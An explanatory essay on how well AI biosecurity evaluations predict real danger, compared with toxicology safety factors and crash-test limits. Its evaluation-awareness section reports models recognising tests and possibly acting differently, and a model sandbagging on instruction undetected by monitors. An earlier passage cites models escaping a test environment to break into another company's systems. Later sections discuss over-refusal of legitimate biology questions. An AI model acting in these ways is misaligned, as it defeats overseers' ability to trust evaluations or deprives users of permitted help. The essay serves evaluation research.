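The chance of seeing no attacks in four years is above 5% for any true rate below 0.75 a year. Four years without an attack therefore could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of almost three attacks every four years. Showing in the same way that the rate was below one attack a century would take about 300 years without an attack.

Even a real AI-assisted attack would do little to validate AI evaluations. Studies of crash ratings compare many car models, but an attack would be a single case, and investigators would still have to work out what the attacker could have done without AI.

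Safeguards would complicate the comparison further, because companies put stricter ones on models that score highly. If the safeguards work, the most capable models might contribute to the fewest attacks. Toxicologists face a similar problem with survivor bias, because nobody learns what an abandoned drug would have done to people.

The lack of field data is more of a problem for biology evaluations than for AI evaluation in general. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington research institute, describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Evaluators have already begun to learn from real incidents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), UK AISI based a new test on recent cases in which models attacked open-source software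 projects.

### Attackers choose their route

Crash tests can cover much of the risk by reproducing common collisions, because nobody picks the angle of an ordinary crash to do the most damage. Someone attacking an AI system, however, can look for the easiest route, including one that no evaluator has tested. The figures below are invented.

| Chance of success | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
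| Route A, which researchers test | 5% | 5% |
| Route B, which they do not test | 2% | 10% |
| Attacker's best chance | 5% | 10% |

A trial of route A would find no uplift, although AI had doubled the attacker's best chance of success. Such a trial can also overstate uplift. If AI raised the chance of success on route A from 1% to 4%, but the chance on route B was 5% with or without AI, a trial of route A would find a fourfold uplift even though the attacker's best chance stayed at 5%.

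*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift trials. One said researchers have to restrict the possible routes "in order to be able to study anything at all", and warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

The example assumes that attackers know which route is best. A badly informed attacker may choose a poor one, so a model could be dangerous just by helping people choose. The Active Site trial could not have detected that kind of help, because the researchers set the tasks.

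Carmakers also adapt to tests, by improving what the tests measure. But regulators can inspect their cars and add a test for a neglected type of crash, whereas attackers try to keep their plans secret.

### Models change faster than trials run

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Righetti, writing for METR, counts four new frontier models released in that time. Participants received two of them, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, which left five days to use the second. The trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models, and its results came out in February 2026.

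Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model was released on 17 November. Those 22 days were too few for an eight-week trial, even if participants had already been recruited.

Righetti accepts that a trial for every release is unrealistic. He proposes running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies can run on each new model. He thinks this is now necessary because models outperform experts on most of the benchmarks that companies once used to help rule out danger. Several models could share one trial, since most of the cost is fixed.

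His proposal resembles the way medical statisticians validate a surrogate endpoint, by plotting its results against the true outcome across many trials. It would have the same weakness at first. If each trial tested one model, running two a year would take six years to produce a dozen data points, and the earliest would describe models nobody used any more. Testing several models separately within each trial would help, but each model would need its own group of participants. The outcome would also still be success at harmless tasks, so a good fit would validate one surrogate against another.

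Righetti points out that releasing a model before running the trial makes sense only if the company can correct a mistake. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

A model may change during a trial even if its name stays the same. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees had noticed more refusals from the "same exact model" after an update, and said that comparing participants from before and after such a change would be like comparing apples and oranges.

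### Three kinds of validity

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025 and discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology and three that the researchers did not expect to publish. Shen Zhou Hong, a lead researcher on the Active Site trial, co-wrote the interview study. The group classified the problems interviewees reported according to the type of validity each one threatens.

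Internal validity concerns whether AI caused the difference between the groups. A randomised trial is stronger here than most field data on crashes. The main threat is that people in the comparison group may use AI anyway. A patient who doesn't receive an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere, but a participant with an internet connection can easily find a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI sites, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

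External validity is how far a result applies to other people, settings and times. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. Users also improve over time. One interviewee expected complete beginners with AI to show little uplift, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Another complained that researchers often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use a newly released model after several years of getting better at using AI. A trial measures how well people use AI now, although release decisions often depend on how well they will use it later.

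Both the tasks and the comparison group raise doubts about construct validity. A cybersecurity researcher worried that the test environments were not realistic enough for the results to matter. "Without AI" also becomes harder to define as companies build AI into search engines and ordinary software. If researchers let the comparison group use last year's models, they measure what the new model adds, which can look small each time even as the total grows.

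Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. A long trial in a realistic setting gives participants more chances to share advice or use forbidden tools, while a short, tightly controlled one may not resemble real work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a single study as evidence about its combination of model, task and participants, not about AI in general.

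The interviews also have limits, since only one interviewee worked for an AI company and the group found many of the others through recommendations from earlier interviewees. But the problems the interviewees described are specific, and several arose in the Active Site trial.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that it tested the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. If governments wait until novices succeed, the warning may come years after the model became useful to people with training. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that experts can weigh a model's advice in a way novices cannot.

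CSIS's guide compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that already has some of its rungs. AI can add missing rungs, such as information or help with a failed experiment, but it does not supply materials or a laboratory. A trained person with a laboratory may be missing only one or two rungs, while a novice is missing most of them.

Two past cases partly support the critics. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had scientifically trained members. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the 2001 anthrax letters. But the sect's biological attacks failed, so even trained people can lack something important.

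The usual reply is that untrained people far outnumber trained ones. Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained ones, and one person in a million in each group would attempt an attack. That gives 100 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones on average. If AI raised a trained attacker's chance of success by 20 percentage points, it would add 0.02 successful attacks on average. Raising an untrained attacker's chance by only 0.02 percentage points would add the same number.

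With these invented figures, novices matter more than experts if the novices' uplift for a complete attack is above 0.02 points, and less if it is below. The dispute is hard to settle because no trial could measure so small a difference. The result also depends on the assumption that trained people are no more likely to attempt an attack than anyone else.

The reply is convincing about who might cause the most harm in the long run, but it doesn't address the critics' point about timing. Testing novices is a reasonable way to study the danger they pose, but it gives poor early warning of danger from experts. OpenAI's 2024 trial included experts, but it tested written answers. Righetti says the Active Site trial directly tested only one kind of threat, though he still finds it informative about other threats because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together.

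### Models that recognise a test

A crash dummy responds the same way whether or not anyone is measuring, but an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may then behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because evaluators are watching, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

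For its GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI used simulated tools to replay 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents. It then searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and found them in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its own tests of deception and sabotage, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

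These figures are minimums because models do not always write down what they suspect, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) says of its own checks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports an example from UK AISI's tests of two Claude models. When evaluators asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. An evaluator counting only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

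Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra did seriously unwanted things 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model had shown signs of suspicion, so openly expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's actions.

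Better-designed tests may make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports that none of the models tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use.

These studies examined whether models behave as their developers intend, not how much they know about biology. In a biology test, the main worry is that a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that when researchers instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. That doesn't show that the model would do so without instructions, but it makes a low score less reassuring. A high score is harder to dismiss, because a model cannot show knowledge it doesn't have.

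### Why a demonstrated ability is only a lower bound

If a model completes a task in a test, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right instructions, tools or extra training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Evaluators try only some of the possible ways to use a model, so

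best score found ≤ best score possible

Their example comes from cybersecurity and uses an old model, GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. After researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Crash researchers also get only a lower bound on injury tolerance when an impact doesn't injure a cadaver, but they can then increase the load until bones break. AI evaluators can set harder tasks, but when the model fails, they can't be sure they have reached its limit.

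A lower bound on test performance is also not a lower bound on danger, because the real work may be harder than the test. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this about their own tasks. But they also say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. Evaluators then need to find only what attackers could find, so a thorough search by a stronger team would be reassuring. Evaluators may have versions of the model without safety training, or be able to train it further on dangerous tasks. Those advantages disappear if attackers can download or steal the model, and a government with large resources might search better than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluations in 2024 were very likely to miss important threats.

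How strongly a failure to find an ability suggests its absence depends on how good the search was. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and evaluators would find it 80% of the time if it were there. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, the chance falls to about 41%. Toxicologists can use drugs that have harmed people to estimate how often an animal test detects harm, but evaluators of biological danger have to guess how often their tests would find a dangerous ability.

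## How are decisions made on surrogates that are only partly validated?

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model even when tests leave it uncertain how dangerous the model is. Regulators of chemicals and cars have made decisions using partly validated surrogates for decades. Toxicologists set the permitted dose far below the dose that did no harm in animals, and crash regulators set a maximum reading on a crash-test dummy that new cars may not exceed. AI companies have relied on tests that can suggest a model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous.

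### Dividing by a hundred

If the highest dose that caused no observed harm in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the permitted human dose is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 35 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. The 100-fold reduction comes from two default factors of 10, one for differences between species and one for variation among humans.

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at FDA, proposed the hundredfold safety margin in 1954. They based it more on judgement than on measurement, and meant it to cover several things, including the frailty of sick people and the combined effect of different chemicals in food. Only later did toxicologists begin to treat it as a factor of ten for differences between species multiplied by a factor of ten for variation among humans.

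Later work gives the first ten some support. Large animals generally clear chemicals more slowly for their weight than small ones do, and the usual rule is that the equivalent dose per kilogram falls with the fourth root of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person and a 250-gram rat, the difference is

(70 / 0.25)^(1/4) ≈ 4

Body size alone therefore accounts for a factor of about 4 out of the 10, leaving a factor of 2.5 for all other differences between rats and people. For a 30-gram mouse, size accounts for a factor of about 7, leaving only 1.4 for the other differences.

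In the 1990s the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each factor of ten into one part for how the body handles a chemical and another for how its tissues respond. The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme adopted a version that splits the ten for species differences into 4 and 2.5, and the ten for human variation into about 3.2 and 3.2. Toxicologists can then replace a part with a measured value. If people cleared a chemical at the same rate as rats, the 4 would become 1, the total factor would fall from 100 to 25, and the permitted dose in the example would rise from 0.5 to 2. Drug data suggest that the allowance for human variation covers most healthy adults, but it can be too small for newborns and for people who inherit slow forms of certain liver enzymes.

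Some critics think that multiplying the two tenfold safety factors, one for differences between rats and people and one for differences among people, is too cautious, because few people need the full allowance for both. Suppose each factor is just large enough for 95% of cases, and the two differences are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, centred on no difference. A combined factor of 26 would then cover 95% of cases, and 100 would cover 99%. But people are usually more sensitive than rats to the same dose per kilogram of body weight, so this calculation overstates the protection the factors give.

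The starting dose can also be wrong. If a dose harms one animal in ten, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that no animal in a group of 20 will be harmed, and toxicologists would then start from a harmful dose.

A fixed safety factor gives little protection when people react in a way the animals cannot. Four species tolerated fialuridine at up to 1,000 times the dose that destroyed patients' livers, so a hundredth of that dose would still have been ten times what the patients took. A hundredth of the highest monkey dose of TGN1412 would have been five times the dose that put six men in intensive care. Drug developers choose doses differently, but these cases show how far a species difference can exceed a factor of 100.

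### A head-injury limit of 700

US rules for frontal crash tests set a limit of 700 on the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which engineers calculate from the acceleration of the dummy's head. NHTSA's star ratings use a curve that converts this reading, H, into the risk of a serious head injury (AIS 3 or worse):

F(H) = Φ[ (ln H − 7.452) / 0.740 ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the number in brackets into a probability. At the limit of 700, the risk is about 11%. A similar curve for moderate or worse injuries gives about 31%. These risks apply to crashes as severe as the test, and most crashes are less severe.

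Choosing a limit means choosing how much risk to accept, because nothing changes abruptly in the skull at 700. A limit of 350 would imply a risk of about 2%, and one of 1,000 about 23%. NHTSA did not divide 700 by a safety factor to allow for doubt about the risk curve. The star ratings give carmakers a reason to go below the limit, but they use the same dummy and curve.

The US limit on the Head Injury Criterion used to be 1,000, calculated over intervals of up to 36 milliseconds. In 2000, NHTSA changed it to 700 over intervals of up to 15 milliseconds. The new limit is stricter for short, sharp blows but more lenient for long ones. A constant acceleration of 60 g for 36 milliseconds would have narrowly failed the old test, but scores only 418 on the new one.

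A car can meet its limits on one surrogate and still endanger people whom that surrogate doesn't represent, as happened with American airbags. The rules required cars to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, so carmakers fitted airbags forceful enough to do it. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to frontal airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes, and many of the dead were children. Airbags saved far more people than that, but tests with the male dummy didn't reveal the danger, and investigators found it only in real crashes. The rule that introduced the limit of 700 also added tests with small female and child dummies.

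### Tests that can clear but not convict

Doctors who suspect a blood clot in the lung often begin with a blood test called D-dimer. Nearly everyone with a clot tests positive, but so do many people without one. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 40%, and a patient has a 15% chance of having a clot. A negative result lowers the chance to about 2%, while a positive one raises it only to about 22%. D-dimer is therefore a rule-out test. A rule-in test has a high specificity, so a positive result is strong evidence of disease. After a positive D-dimer test, doctors can order a scan, which is good at both confirming and ruling out a clot.

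AI companies used biology question sets as rule-out tests, but when a model scored highly, evaluators had no equivalent of the scan.

Once every model tests positive, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who estimated a 15% chance of danger before the test should still estimate 15% afterwards.

### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic had to make such a decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reported many biology tests, but none of them established whether the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic left the question open and applied the safeguards, treating them as necessary unless tests showed otherwise.

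OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

Of the eight developers that Ho and Berg examined in June 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released no information about whether they tested for biological risk, so they did not have to face the question. Ho and Berg also point out that a company that does its own testing has an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions. A rule that requires precautions from any company that cannot rule out danger has the same weakness, because it puts the heaviest burden on companies that test.

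### A second threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, defines the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the company's current policy. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

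Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and 0.58 on virology troubleshooting questions, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic concluded from these results only that the model "may" cross CB-1, the first threshold, but it treats the model as having crossed it and calls that conservative. Anthropic also plans to drop a third test, on evading DNA suppliers' checks, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work.

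For CB-2, the company relies more on expert judgment. Biology experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a zero. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist.

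In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This seems to be some evidence that a model can replace scarce expertise, which is the CB-2 question, but five written plans are a small sample.

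Anthropic nevertheless judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive exercises. These come closer to the real question than a question set does, but they are slow to repeat and involve few people.

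Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also concluded that the model crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either.

In each case the company applied strong biology safeguards to the public version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable, the public version, has the safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. A mistaken verdict on CB-2 would therefore do less damage than if anyone could use the model without safeguards.

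### Would the tests catch a sudden advance?

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but he doubts the method. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes exercises from the system card in which graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The numbers rise a little with each model, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what number would have triggered the threshold. He expects someone to find a way around the models' weaknesses eventually, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

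The worry is reasonable, because Anthropic's case rests on particular failings of the model, such as poor judgement about which ideas are new. A team that learned to supply that judgement might get much more out of the same model, and 16-hour exercises leave little time to learn. In Anthropic's favour, its experts try to find such methods, and feasibility scores of 3 out of 10 are some way below the danger point. But nobody knows how large that margin is, because nobody knows how feasibility on paper relates to success in a laboratory.

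The threshold has also changed. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it once covered models that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and that a 2026 revision, which he calls a weakening, narrowed it to models that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Soon afterwards Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the old wording. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers the new definition reasonable as the main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. He also expects any leading company to change a threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless.

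*Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, describes a broader shift in the same direction. Since February 2026, the company's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. This suits evidence that is seldom conclusive, but it leaves more to the company's discretion. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes that companies commit in advance to intermediate levels. When the only threshold is the end point, any missing evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". With intermediate levels, partial evidence would trigger extra precautions, and a company that wanted to avoid them would have to explain why. The levels would still be surrogates, but a company would find it harder to choose them after seeing the results.

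### Two kinds of mistake

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of false reassurance | How people discover false reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | A useful product stays off the market | People take in a harmful dose, perhaps for years | Case reports and population studies |
| Cars | A carmaker redesigns a safe car | People suffer injuries in cars that passed | Crash records |
| AI and biology | Researchers and patients lose useful answers | An attacker gets help that could lead to mass deaths | Perhaps only an attack |

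In AI, false alarms became very visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The company tuned its safeguards conservatively and passed restricted questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions affected at under 5%, but that average includes people who never ask about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards blocked almost everything for people who did. Some sessions stopped mid-task. Even after an update, one observer joked that the model still refused basic questions about human reproduction.

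Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the August update reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. The update kept restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for vaccine research and for weapons.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures both mistakes with 542 prompts that specialists wrote. Some are hazardous enough that a model should refuse to answer them for ordinary users. The rest are harmless or close to the boundary, and a model should answer them.

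| | Hazardous prompts refused | Other prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97% to 99% |

In a week, Anthropic got Opus 5.5 to answer many more legitimate questions while still refusing almost as many hazardous ones, which means that many of the earlier false alarms had added no protection on this test.

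Stopping more hazardous questions still means refusing many more legitimate ones. In an invented batch of a million biology questions, 100 of them hazardous, Opus 5.5 would let through one hazardous question and refuse about 433,000 legitimate ones at the November rates. Grok 4.7 would let through 20 and refuse about 20,000. Opus 5.5 would refuse roughly 22,000 more legitimate questions for each additional hazardous one it stopped. The true figure is probably lower, because ordinary questions are further from the boundary than SecureBio's. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often an answer to a hazardous question would lead to an attack, which nobody has measured.

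### Is precaution justified without validation?

Supporters of precaution can put their case as a simple inequality. Let p be the chance that a model without safeguards would contribute to a catastrophe, L the loss, s the share of that risk the safeguards remove, and C their cost. They are worth having if

p × s × L > C

If the loss would be 100,000 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards remove half the risk, their expected benefit exceeds their cost whenever the risk, p, is above 1 in 50,000. Decision-makers can conclude that the risk might be that high without a validated surrogate.

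Another argument for acting early is that safeguards take time to build. Righetti writes in the article for METR that safeguards against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waits for a trial to demonstrate danger would have to build them in a hurry or delay its product. Starting early also gives a company time to reduce false alarms, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

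In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suggests that the users of concern exist, but it is the company's own account of what the work could have supported, and it does not show how much the model had helped them.

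The same inequality also gives critics grounds to object to the precautions. If L is large enough, it justifies almost any restriction, including one that blocks every biology question, and it ignores delays to vaccines or treatments unless someone includes them in C. A low p is also very hard to establish, so the precautions might never end. The Active Site trial gives critics some support because it found no significant benefit to novices. That does not make the 2025 precautions a mistake, since the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit and the companies had to decide before anyone knew the result.

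Precautions can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month period in which the filters for biological weapons were off during 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's contractors. An estimate of s that assumed the filters were running would have been too high for those exchanges.

On balance, the argument for precaution is stronger when the safeguards impose little burden, can be adjusted and target a narrow set of topics. It weakens as they extend to ordinary biology. The older fields also revise their precautions as evidence arrives. Toxicologists shrink a safety factor when they have measured the difference it stands for, and FDA's Animal Rule requires companies to study a treatment in people once that becomes possible. AI companies have no comparable duty. Righetti's twice-yearly trials could provide evidence for revising precautions at the first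 threshold, which concerns people with basic training. The verdicts of September and November 2026 depended on the second threshold, and testing that would require teams of experts working on something new.
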